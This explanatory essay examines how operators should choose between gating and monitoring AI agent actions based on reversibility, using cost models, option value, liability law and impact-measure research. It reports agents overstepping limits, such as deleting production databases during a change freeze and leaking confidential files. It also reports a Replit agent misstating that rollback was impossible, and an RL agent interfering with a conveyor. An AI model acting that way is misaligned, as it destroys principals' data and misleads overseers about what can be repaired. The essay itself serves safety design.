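# Using reversibility to decide between preventing and monitoring AI failures

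## What it means for an AI failure to be recoverable

Anyone who builds or runs an AI system has to decide, for each way it could fail, whether to prevent the failure or catch it afterwards and repair the damage. One proposed rule bases this choice on reversibility. The operator prevents failures whose damage nobody could repair, either by making them impossible or by requiring a check first, and handles the rest by letting the system act, watching what it does and correcting its mistakes. Checking everything would be safer, but checks take time and attention. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for businesses from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats continuous human oversight of everything agentic systems do as impractical at scale.

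One company in the guidance, Dayos, works roughly by this rule. It handles internal IT requests with an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running code or changing a record. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos rated about 60% of requests, such as password resets, as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent has no role in the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of software to live systems.

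A failure mode is a particular way in which an AI system can go wrong, such as deleting the wrong data. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, and one call can cause a failure. Structural prevention means designing a system so that it cannot cause a particular harm, for example by withholding the permission it would need. IMDA prefers this to written instructions for the riskier actions, because a model can fail to follow an instruction but cannot call a tool that access controls block. A gate is a check that an action must pass before it runs, made by a fixed rule, a person or a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). The engineer's approval at Dayos is a gate. Monitoring means watching what a system does in order to find failures and respond to them, as in the biweekly audit. It leads to a repair only if the detection lag, the time between a failure and its discovery,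 is shorter than the undo window, the time during which someone can still repair the failure.

Suppose a company gives an agent write access to its customer database and email account so that it can update records and answer customers. The agent could leave a reply quoting the wrong price in the drafts folder. It could overwrite one customer's record with another's details while last night's backup still holds the right ones. It could delete both the database and its backups. Or it could email a confidential file to people outside the company. Applying the rule requires deciding whether each of these failures is recoverable, and the name of the action ("write", "delete", "send") is often not enough to tell.

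### Five questions about repair

An AI failure is recoverable, or reversible, if someone can restore or compensate for its effects in time and at acceptable cost. It is irreversible if no restoration or adequate compensation is available in practice. A stricter definition would count every failure as irreversible. Sunstein (2008) observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible because time is linear. For example, someone who plays tennis this afternoon has lost those working hours for good.

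Most of the terms in that definition are matters of degree. *POLAR* (2026), a system for screening agents' tool calls, gives full credit to an action with an exact inverse, partial credit to one that someone can compensate for, and none to one with side effects outside the system. Other researchers sort actions into several formal classes. In most cases, recoverability depends on whether anyone saved the earlier state, who can restore it, how long they have, how much money or effort the repair takes, and whether anyone outside has already seen the change or acted on it.

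*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) requires a full record of the earlier state for exact restoration, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. In one of the paper's tests, a tool changed values in a small database, and the change became final before the tool had finished running, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi could restore the old values when they had saved them beforehand. Sometimes, even for the same action, whether a copy exists depends on details that few people would think to check. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor came back in none of the three.

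Someone also has to be able to get to the copy and use it. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The backups were in the same storage volume and were deleted too. The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything.

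Railway recovered the data that PocketOS's agent had deleted, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, explains that the company keeps off-site disaster copies whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion looked permanent to the customer, but the host could repair it. Another Railway customer later asked for the same rescue in a help-forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole storage volume, which Railway has safeguards for, while this customer had erased data from inside a database that was still running.

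People and agents misjudge in both directions whether damage can be undone, so an agent's own statement about whether its damage is final is weak evidence. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, during what Fortune (2025) described as a freeze on all changes. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway and it worked, according to his posts collected by the AI Incident Database.

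The time available to undo an action can depend on an incidental detail, such as which button or command started it. A person who deleted a Railway volume from the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Deletions through the programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab reported that Railway has since extended the 48 hours to both. Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. That window would help much less with an error that goes unnoticed for a month, such as a wrong phone number in a record nobody opens.

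A recoverable failure can still cause losses that recovery does not undo. Before the recovery, Crane spent a Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers waited at the counter for cars. He expected the mismatches in payment records to take weeks to clear up. The later recovery did not restore the time people lost that day. Sunstein has good reason to put harms that are "difficult and expensive to reverse" alongside irreversible ones, and any comparison between preventing a failure and repairing it has to include this lost time and work.

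Repairing a failure can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi let a simulated agent edit a text file, had someone else change the file afterwards, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. A procedure that merged the versions kept that work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

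Restoring a backup cannot undo what other people have already seen. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), an operator can always cut an agent's context and accumulated information back to an earlier point, but can only partly roll back the outside world. The undo function in *L3M* (2026), a software framework for running agents, has the same limit. Outsiders may also have acted on the change. IMDA notes that a modification becomes hard to reverse once it triggers obligations such as a contract or a sale.

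This last question helps identify some failures that look harmless. Dayos includes access requests in its fully automated tier on the ground that every action there is reversible. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent gave to the wrong person, but that person still knows whatever they read in the meantime.

### Restoration, compensation and severity

Restoration returns what was affected to its earlier state. Compensation makes up for a harm without restoring that state, as when a rental firm refunds a customer whose booking it lost. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, allows for both when he calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if what can be done "is not enough".

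Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable when a known further step leads, at a bounded cost, to a state that the party behind the agent accepts as equivalent. That party may not be the one who was harmed. The rental firm may consider a refund sufficient when a family stranded at an airport does not. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that the existence of a refund command does not show that all the consequences are bounded. Some losses cannot be fully made up for with money. Sunstein's example is the extinction of a species, which people can put a price on but which remains different in kind from anything the money would buy. A leaked medical history is arguably closer to that kind of loss than to a lost booking.

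Severity is a separate matter from either form of repair. In environmental law, Sunstein's earlier paper *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones, since a harm can be either without being both. The same holds for the agent with the customer database:

| | Recoverable | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | The agent quotes the wrong price in a draft, and an employee corrects it before sending. | The agent misspells a customer's name in an email that the customer has already read. |
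| **Large harm** | The agent deletes the customer database, and sales stop for an afternoon while staff restore a complete copy from separate storage. | The agent emails a file of customers' bank details to outsiders. |

A company that sorted failures by reversibility alone would try to prevent the misspelt name and only monitor for the deletion. Dayos guards against this by also scoring severity. But its tiers pair low severity with full reversibility and high severity with limited reversibility, so failures in the table's two mixed cells don't clearly fit any tier.

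### Sorting four failures of one agent

The wrong draft is the easy case because any employee can fix it in a minute and no outsider has read it. The undo window closes when someone sends the draft, so monitoring here means having a person read it first.

The overwritten record is recoverable too, as long as the company keeps the backup from before the error. Staff should restore only that record, because restoring the whole database from last night would erase everything their colleagues entered today. If the warehouse has already shipped an order to the wrong address, restoring the record won't bring the parcel back, and the company will have to compensate for the mistake. The rule still assigns this failure to monitoring, provided somebody notices it in time.

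If a company loses its backups along with its database, it has to treat the loss as irreversible, and under the rule it should use structural prevention or a gate. PocketOS did get its data back from copies, but its founder had not known that those copies would save it. When a company decides in advance what its agent may do, it can count only on copies that it knows about and has confirmed someone can restore.

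The company cannot undo sending the confidential file, even if it has other copies, because the harm comes from what the recipients now know. It may be able to limit the damage by changing exposed passwords and compensating the people affected. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reported a test by the data-security company Cyberhaven in which agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in the subject, and the tasks involved publishing material externally, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary office work. The result is still reason enough to take the failure seriously when an agent can send email unsupervised.

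The rule gives usable answers for these four, but there are reasons to doubt that reversibility should decide the matter alone. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* considers reversibility together with the stakes of an action and the freedom an agent's design allows it. It calls for more real-time monitoring of irreversible actions, which conflicts with a rule that reserves monitoring for reversible ones. Srikumar's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* adds that constraints assume someone can predict the failure, while monitoring exists for failures nobody predicted. The rule can't cover those failures, because a company can't sort a failure mode it has never thought of. Is reversibility the right property to sort failures by, and if so, is it enough without other factors?

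## When blocking a failure costs less than repairing it

Reversibility matters to an operator largely because of its effect on costs. The company whose agent can edit the customer database and send email has four options for each kind of action. It can do nothing, put a gate in front of the action, monitor for failures and repair them, or use a gate and monitoring together. The average cost of each option depends on seven quantities:

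- p, the chance that an action is harmful
- L, the loss from a harmful action that nobody repairs
- g, the share of harmful actions that the gate stops
- k, the cost of the gate for each action, including delays and harmless actions that it blocks by mistake
- d, the share of failures that monitoring catches while repair is still possible
- r, the cost of a repair, including any loss that remains after it
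- m, the cost of monitoring for each action

With no safeguards, the company loses L on a share p of its actions. With a gate, it pays k for every action and still loses L on the harmful actions the gate misses, which are a share p(1 − g) of the total. With monitoring alone, every harmful action goes ahead. The company catches a share d of them, pays r to repair each one, and loses L on each of the rest. With both safeguards, it has to find and repair only the harmful actions the gate misses.

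| Option | Average cost per action |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | pL |
| Gate | k + p(1 − g)L |
| Monitoring | m + p[dr + (1 − d)L] |
| Both | k + m + p(1 − g)[dr + (1 − d)L] |

A company that already monitors should add a gate if the gate saves more than it costs. Subtracting the last line of the table from the one above it gives the condition:

k < pg[dr + (1 − d)L]

The bracket is the average cost of a harmful action when monitoring is in place, and pg is the share of all actions that are harmful and that the gate would stop. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used a similar test, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The bracket replaces Hand's single figure for the harm because monitoring lets the company repair some of the harm.

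### Four failures, priced

Suppose that one action in a thousand is harmful. The gate is an employee's approval, which stops 89% of harmful actions and costs $2 of the employee's time. Monitoring costs 5 cents per action, and a repair costs $200. These figures are illustrative. The four failures below differ only in the size of the unrepaired loss and in how often monitoring catches them in time.

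| Failure | L | d | Do nothing | Monitoring | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, with a tested backup and an alarm | $100,000 | 0.99 | $100.00 | $1.25 | $13.00 | $2.18 |
| Confidential file emailed to outsiders | $100,000 | 0 | $100.00 | $100.05 | $13.00 | $13.05 |
| Misspelt name in an email the customer has read | $500 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.55 | $2.06 | $2.11 |
| Overwritten records, which staff often notice too late | $100,000 | 0.5 | $100.00 | $50.15 | $13.00 | $7.56 |

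Sorting by reversibility gives the right answer for the deleted database. Monitoring alone is cheapest, because staff almost always restore the data in time. Approval would save the company another $1.07 per action on average, but it costs $2.

It also gives the right answer for the confidential file, where approval cuts the average cost from $100 to $13. Of that $13, $11 is harm that the employee fails to stop. The company could stop every such email through structural prevention, by removing the agent's permission to send attachments outside the company. This is better than approval if losing the feature costs less than $13 per action.

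The misspelt name is also permanent, so sorting by reversibility alone would mean spending about $2 on approval to avoid an average loss of 50 cents. Even that loss assumes the mistake costs $500, which is a high estimate.

Overwriting records is the most expensive mistake. A backup exists, so the rule assigns this mistake to monitoring, at a cost of $50.15 per action. But staff find only half of the errors before the backup expires. Adding approval lowers the cost to $7.56, and would still be worthwhile if approval itself cost $44.

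Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify requiring approval, and a repairable failure may need approval if people often miss it. With these figures, approval is worth adding whenever the average harmful action costs more than about $2,250 under monitoring, whether that cost is a permanent loss or a repair bill. A company that caught and repaired every failure should still pay for approval if each repair cost $3,000, and a repair like Crane's, with its lost Saturday and weeks of mismatched payment records, could easily cost that much. If a failure costs $200 to repair when caught in time and $100,000 when missed, approval is worthwhile if monitoring catches fewer than about 98% of failures in time.

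Few companies will know these quantities precisely, and p is probably the hardest to estimate because harmful actions are rare. For some failures a rough guess is enough. Approval for emails with confidential attachments is worth adding if at least about one in 44,000 is harmful. The deleted database requires a much more precise estimate, because approval would become worth adding if p were 0.002 instead of 0.001.

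The price of the gate matters as much. Suppose an automatic check costs 5 cents and stops only half of harmful actions. It would save more than it costs for all four failures, including the misspelt name, where it would lower the average cost from 50 cents to 30. A company might therefore run a cheap, weak check on everything and have employees review only the actions where the expected loss is large. This only works if the check rarely blocks harmless actions. If it stopped one harmless email in a hundred and each stop cost $50 in delay, those delays alone would add about 50 cents to k.

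The formula for using both safeguards holds only if their misses are independent, meaning that monitoring catches failures that got past the gate at the same rate as any others. But if the employee who approves a change and the colleague who later reviews it rely on the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same errors. In the worst case for the overwritten records, monitoring would catch none of the errors that got past approval, and using both safeguards would cost $13.05 instead of $7.56, slightly more than approval alone.

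The formulas also treat each action separately, which undervalues monitoring for irreversible failures. Nobody can take back the first confidential email, but a company that notices it within minutes can stop the agent before it sends twenty more. This is a good reason to monitor irreversible actions in real time, as the Partnership on AI recommends. Monitoring that is fast enough to interrupt an action before it takes effect works as a gate and belongs under g and k in the model.

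### The value of waiting

In the cost model, the company either lets an action through or stops it for good. Holding the action back until someone knows more is often better. The value of waiting is easiest to see in a larger decision with two periods.

Suppose a developer can release a system but cannot withdraw it afterwards. The release earns 10 in the first period. In the second, it either earns another 50, with probability 0.6, or causes a loss of 60, with probability 0.4. If the developer waits, it earns nothing in the first period but learns which case holds, and then releases the system only if it will earn the 50. If the developer can withdraw the system, it can release now and withdraw before the second-period loss occurs.

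| | Good case (0.6) | Bad case (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release permanently now | 60 | −50 | 16 |
| Wait, then decide | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Release now, withdraw if the case is bad | 60 | 10 | 40 |

Waiting is worth almost twice as much as a permanent release, because the developer gives up 10 in the first period but gains a chance to avoid the bad case. A developer who compared a permanent release only with never releasing would still release, because 16 is more than zero.

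Economists call the value of this information quasi-option value, which is what a decision-maker gains from being able to learn more before making an irreversible commitment. It equals the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting and learning nothing. A developer who waited, learned nothing and released anyway would expect 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60, or 6. Waiting and learning is worth 30, so the quasi-option value is 24. The developer gives up 10 by waiting, so the net advantage of waiting over releasing at once is 14.

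The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced it for decisions about wild land, which a developer can build on later but cannot then return to wilderness. They showed that preserving the land is worth more once the decision-maker considers the chance to learn about its benefits. This holds even for someone who cares only about the average outcome. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea and called it option value.

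According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. In the example, the developer would release at once if any of these were missing. A developer who already knew that the good case held would earn 60 by releasing. One who could withdraw the system would expect 40 from releasing now and 30 from waiting, and one who expected to learn nothing would expect 16 from releasing now and 6 from waiting. Even when all three conditions hold, a confident enough developer shouldn't wait. Here, permanent release becomes the better choice once the probability of the good case exceeds five in six.

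Learning is the most doubtful condition for AI systems. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that in Arrow and Fisher's setting, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. An AI developer, however, may learn most about a system's failures from people using it. If use were the only source of information, waiting would be worth 6 and permanent release 16, so releasing would be better. But a small trial that the developer can end might give the same information. The trial would then be worth 31, even if it earned only 1 in the first period.

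The figure of 40 for a release that the developer can withdraw is also too high if withdrawal comes late, because in the bad case the system can cause harm before the developer notices and withdraws it. If that harm is above 25, waiting is better than releasing now, even though the developer can withdraw the system at any time. Detection lag therefore matters here as much as it did for the overwritten records. A model with open weights is closer to the row for permanent release, because anyone can download and keep it.

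Waiting can be just as useful for a single action. If an agent asks to delete old records and nobody is sure whether the accounts department still needs them, the company can hold the request for a day and ask, paying only for an extra day of storage. Railway's 48-hour window for restoring deleted volumes is even better for its customers, because the agent can carry on as though the data were gone while someone checks whether it is still needed.

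### When the argument for waiting fails

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the idea that the more people expect to learn, the more they should avoid irreversible choices now. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) proves that the effect holds for all-or-nothing choices, but also identifies cases where it reverses.

The proof for all-or-nothing choices starts from the fact that an irreversible choice leaves no further decision to make, so better information later has no value. Keeping the choice open lets someone use that information, so the prospect of learning more can only make this option better. If it was already the better option when they expected to learn little, it is still better when they expect to learn more.

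Epstein also showed that the effect can hold when the choice is how much to do, not just whether to act. In one of his examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways and can pave more later but never less. The more the planner will learn before the next decision, the less land they should pave now.

In Epstein's model of saving, the irreversibility effect can be reversed. A person divides their wealth between three periods without knowing what return their later savings will earn. They can't recover what they spend in the first period, so spending is the irreversible choice. If they expect better information about the return, they have a reason to save more, because they will have more wealth to invest wisely. But they can also expect to do better with any given amount of savings, which is a reason to spend more today. Which reason is stronger depends on the person's relative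 risk aversion, a measure of how much they dislike gambling with a given share of their wealth. If it is below 1, they save more. At exactly 1 the two reasons cancel out, and above 1 they spend more in the first period.

A firm can face the same ambiguity. Epstein considered a firm that must order machines before hiring workers and learns more about the price of its product in between. If workers can easily do the job of machines, the firm should order fewer machines and adjust later by hiring. If workers are poor substitutes for machines, the prospect of learning more can lead the firm to order more machines at the start.

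Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) reached a similar result for a product whose use may cause damage later. They found that people who expect science to tell them how serious the damage will be should cut back sooner because of that expectation only if their prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much someone dislikes a gamble of a fixed size, and prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads them to save. For the preferences in Epstein's savings model, with relative risk aversion a and consumption c, prudence is (a + 1)/c and absolute risk aversion is a/c. The condition then reduces to a < 1, and Epstein's savings result also changes direction at a = 1. Gollier, Jullien and Treich call such conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

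*The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) later found that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. It still fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

These exceptions matter when deciding how much to do, such as how many of its records a company should let agents rewrite this year. The prospect of better tools next year isn't necessarily a reason to allow fewer, and it may be a reason to allow more if those tools will make any damage easier to handle. The exceptions don't weaken the case for waiting before an all-or-nothing step, such as deleting the only copy of a database or publishing a model's weights.

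Another objection, which Sunstein raised, is that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. Money that a country spends on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, for instance, is as hard to get back as the emissions are to remove. The OECD makes a related point about equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. In the two-period example, waiting might let a competitor take part of the market for good. If waiting reduced the later gain from 50 to below about 27, permanent release would be the better choice.

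The same problem can arise with a single action. Suppose an agent detects a thief using a stolen password at three in the morning and asks for permission to delete the account. If the gate holds the request until an employee wakes up, the delay may let the thief copy the whole customer database, which can't be undone. Deleting the account can't be undone either, so the rule "choose the reversible option" doesn't help, and the company has to compare the sizes of the two losses. Often, another option keeps both losses small. The agent could suspend the account without asking and leave the deletion for later, since an employee can easily reactivate a suspended account in the morning.

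### Losses too large to average

Averages are a good guide to what the company will pay for misspelt names, because chance variation evens out over thousands of emails, but they are a poor guide to a failure that would put it out of business. If one action in a thousand would cause such a failure and the gate stops 89% of those actions, the chance of disaster from any single action is about one in 9,000. Over 10,000 actions, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is about 67%. To bring that chance below 1%, the gate would have to stop about 99.9% of harmful actions.

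The formulas do not work if a loss has no upper limit. If L is infinite, any gate that stops even some failures is worth any finite cost. The formulas also cannot rank a good gate above a poor one, because both leave an infinite expected loss. Someone could then justify almost any precaution by describing a terrible outcome and giving it a tiny probability. They could use the same reasoning to reject the precaution if it also had a tiny chance of causing an unlimited loss.

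One solution is to limit the probability of the loss instead of putting a price on it. A developer might choose the cheapest safeguards that keep the chance of the disaster below one in a million over the system's whole life. The developer can then compare gates again, because a gate that stops more harmful actions lowers the probability further. But the limit is a value judgement, and nobody can measure the probability of a failure that has never happened. Structural prevention depends less on such estimates. If an agent has no access to a system, the company doesn't need to know how often the agent would misuse it, but it must be sure the agent can't get in another way.

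Some losses would also prevent any later correction. In the two-period example, the developer who released too early lost 60 but could go on making decisions. If the bad case also left it unable to make any more decisions, the loss would have to include the value of every later choice it could have made, including the chance to learn from this mistake. Any finite estimate of that value would be mostly guesswork. Irreversibility should be weighted separately for such losses, whereas realistic estimates of L and d already account for most of it when a file is leaked or a database is deleted.

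### Rules in advance or damages afterwards

In the cases so far, the company that chooses the safeguards also bears the losses. If the losses fall on other people, it can calculate its own costs correctly and still choose too little protection. The law corrects this in two main ways. Regulation requires precautions before anything goes wrong, much as a gate does. Liability lets the company act as it likes but makes it pay for any harm afterwards, which is closer to monitoring and repair.

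In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) argues that liability works better than regulation if companies know more about their risks than regulators do. Regulation works better if those who cause harm could not pay for it in full or might never be sued. The choice also depends on the administrative costs of each system.

Inability to pay is especially important for large, irreversible harms. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gave the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Since they can lose only what they have, they will treat the harm as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

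A gate can be worth adding for society but not for the company that would pay for it. Suppose that one action in a million would cause $1 billion of irreversible harm to the public and that a gate would stop 89% of such actions. The gate is worth $890 per action to society. A company with assets of $10 million can lose only $10 million, so the gate is worth $8.90 per action to the company. If the victims have only a 50% chance of tracing the harm to the company and suing, this falls to $4.45. The company would turn down a gate that cost $50 per action, even though it would save society almost eighteen times as much.

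Insurance only partly solves the problem. If Shavell's injurer bought full cover for the $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne themselves, so they may sensibly buy less cover or none. Injurers who do buy cover may also become less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions. An insurer can check whether a company has installed a safety device more easily than how well it trains its staff. Similarly, it could presumably check whether a company has withheld a permission from an AI agent more easily than whether the company's reviewers read what they approve.

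A company's incentive to be careful also depends on the legal standard. Strict liability makes companies pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were, while a negligence rule exempts them if they took proper care. Shavell found that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care removes the whole penalty rather than only making it less likely. But even a negligence rule won't lead a company to take proper care if its assets are small enough.

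Regulation can also be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that the regulator knows how harms vary across companies but can't tell which company poses which risk, so it has to set one standard for all of them. A law that required a person to approve every irreversible action by an AI agent would have the same defect. It would make companies spend $2 on each email to prevent misspelt names, and it might still be too lax for the most dangerous actions.

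Shavell concluded that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would choose if regulation were the only protection, and the threat of liability leads companies that pose larger risks to do more. This stops working if companies have too little money to pay damages or too little chance of being sued. Liability then adds no protection beyond the standard, so the regulator has to set it as high as it would without liability.

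A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would hold the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company can pay. This would give each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. The proposal is modeled on American state guaranty associations, which deal with the failure of insurance companies. But compensation would still be limited to what the whole industry can pay, and money can't remedy some of these harms.

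*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes that, for harms that are impossible to compensate in practice, courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases related to the larger risk. A developer would in effect pay for the possible disaster each time a minor accident revealed the same danger. This could give developers a strong reason to take care if minor accidents happen first and courts can tell which ones signal a larger risk.

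Liability may also discourage developers from looking for dangers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over advanced AI but argues that lawsuits after the fact are not enough, because developers are in the best position to discover new risks, and what they find and disclose could later count against them in court. The paper therefore calls for regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate these risks properly. A company that fears what it might find has a reason not to measure p in the cost model, and without some estimate of p, neither the company nor a regulator can tell whether a gate is justified.

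## Teaching a learning system to avoid irreversible changes

A company can estimate the cost of a failure only if somebody has thought of it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to prevent unforeseen failures by training agents to avoid irreversible changes in general, without a list of which changes matter. An agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. By trial and error, it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that bring as much total reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor slightly below 1.

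The designer's reward describes little beyond the task. Suppose a robot earns 50 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point for every extra step. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot saves a point by walking through it, and the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. The designer could add one, but the lamps and cables in the room would need penalties too. Correcting the reward after the robot breaks a vase can only prevent later accidents, because the damage is already done.

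### Staying where return is possible

Early work dealt with damage during learning. Most algorithms assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, so that no mistake was permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that this assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which may be unable to recover from a crash. Their method takes as inputs a home state, the agent's current beliefs about its surroundings, and a safety level δ. It allows only policies that the agent could abandon at any moment and still return to the home state with probability at least δ.

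This condition applies to whole policies because forbidding particular states or actions is not enough. The same action can be safe when the agent takes it once and ruinous when the agent keeps repeating it. A way back must exist, and the agent must also know what it is. PocketOS had the same difficulty after its database disappeared, because a copy existed but nobody at the company knew of it.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They therefore used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently but that rules out some safe policies. In one small test, a step had a one-in-five chance of cutting off the agent's return. The method treated this chance as two in five, so the agent took the step only when δ was 0.6 or lower.

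They also simulated a rover on real terrain data from Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, and an ordinary exploration algorithm soon drove it into a crater. Over 15,000 steps, the safe explorer reduced its uncertainty about the terrain 2.4 times as much as the ordinary one with δ at 0.98, and 11 times as much with δ at 0.70. Caution improved exploration here because a stuck rover gathers no new information, but with δ at 1, the most cautious setting, the rover could not explore safely at all. Planning was also slow, at about six seconds per step with δ at 0.98. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later described the method as computationally demanding even for small problems.

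Eysenbach and colleagues replaced much of this planning with learning in their 2017 paper *Leave No Trace*. Their agent learns one policy for doing the task and a reset policy for returning to its starting conditions. It also learns to estimate how well the reset policy would do from each state. If an action would push that estimate too low, the agent abandons the attempt and the reset policy takes over. This requires no map, but the estimate comes from experience, so it may be unreliable for states the agent has never visited. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a related approach, in which a classifier judges whether the agent is already in an irreversible state and needs a person to step in.

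Learning without outside resets is still hard. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests it in eight robot-handling settings with an adjustable degree of irreversibility. As that degree rose, agents without resets kept ending up in states they could not leave, even when they were designed for reset-free learning. Agents that were reset after each attempt kept learning. *REVERSAL-BENCH* also tests a safety shield that intervenes before an irreversible failure. The shield accurately predicted which states were recoverable, but recovery worked mainly when the agent could still avoid the irreversible state. For an object about to roll off a table, this favours preventing the fall over trying to recover afterwards.

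### Counting what the agent can no longer reach

A strict requirement to keep the starting state within reach would forbid making an omelette, because nobody can put an egg back together. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used a penalty instead, which a large enough reward can outweigh. A penalty of this kind is an impact measure, a formula that penalises a learning system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. At each step the agent receives

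task reward − β × d(current; baseline)

where d measures how far the current state has departed from some baseline state and β sets how much that matters.

Their measure, relative reachability, starts from how easily the agent can get from one state to another. R(x; y) is a discount factor raised to the number of steps that the fastest route from x to y takes, or 0 if there is no route. With a factor of 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97. If the agent moves two steps further off, this falls to 0.95, a loss of 0.02. If the agent makes the state unreachable, it loses the whole 0.97. The penalty averages such losses over all states and ignores gains:

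d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

For example, suppose an agent can be in either of two rooms, and each of two vases in the hallway between them can be whole or broken, which makes eight states. With the discount factor set to 1 for simplicity, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach and 0 for the rest. At the start, the agent can reach all eight.

| Route to the other room | States lost | Relative reachability penalty | Penalty for losing the starting state |
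|---|---|---|---|
| Around both vases | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Through one vase | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Through both vases | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |

The last column shows a simpler penalty, suggested in earlier work, that depends only on whether the agent can return to where it began. Suppose the agent must break one vase to finish its task, β is 10, and the agent loses 1 point by going around the other vase. Under relative reachability, breaking the other vase would add 2.5 points of penalty, so the agent goes around it. Under the simpler penalty, breaking it adds nothing, so the agent breaks it to save the point.

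Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. A box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would stay for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Even the careful push made the exact starting state unreachable, because pushing the box back would leave the agent on the other side of it. Agents with the simpler penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability almost always pushed it aside.

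Relative reachability counts states, though, which is a poor way to measure harm. In a hallway with a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking all of them. The penalty also depends on how someone describes the world. If the agent could also put a vase in any of ten places, the vase would have ten whole states and one broken one, and the penalty for breaking it would be 0.91 instead of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but people would again have to do some of the work of specifying what matters.

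### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works if the agent is the only source of change. In one of the gridworlds, however, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the relative reachability penalty and a starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to prevent it. Researchers call this interference. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

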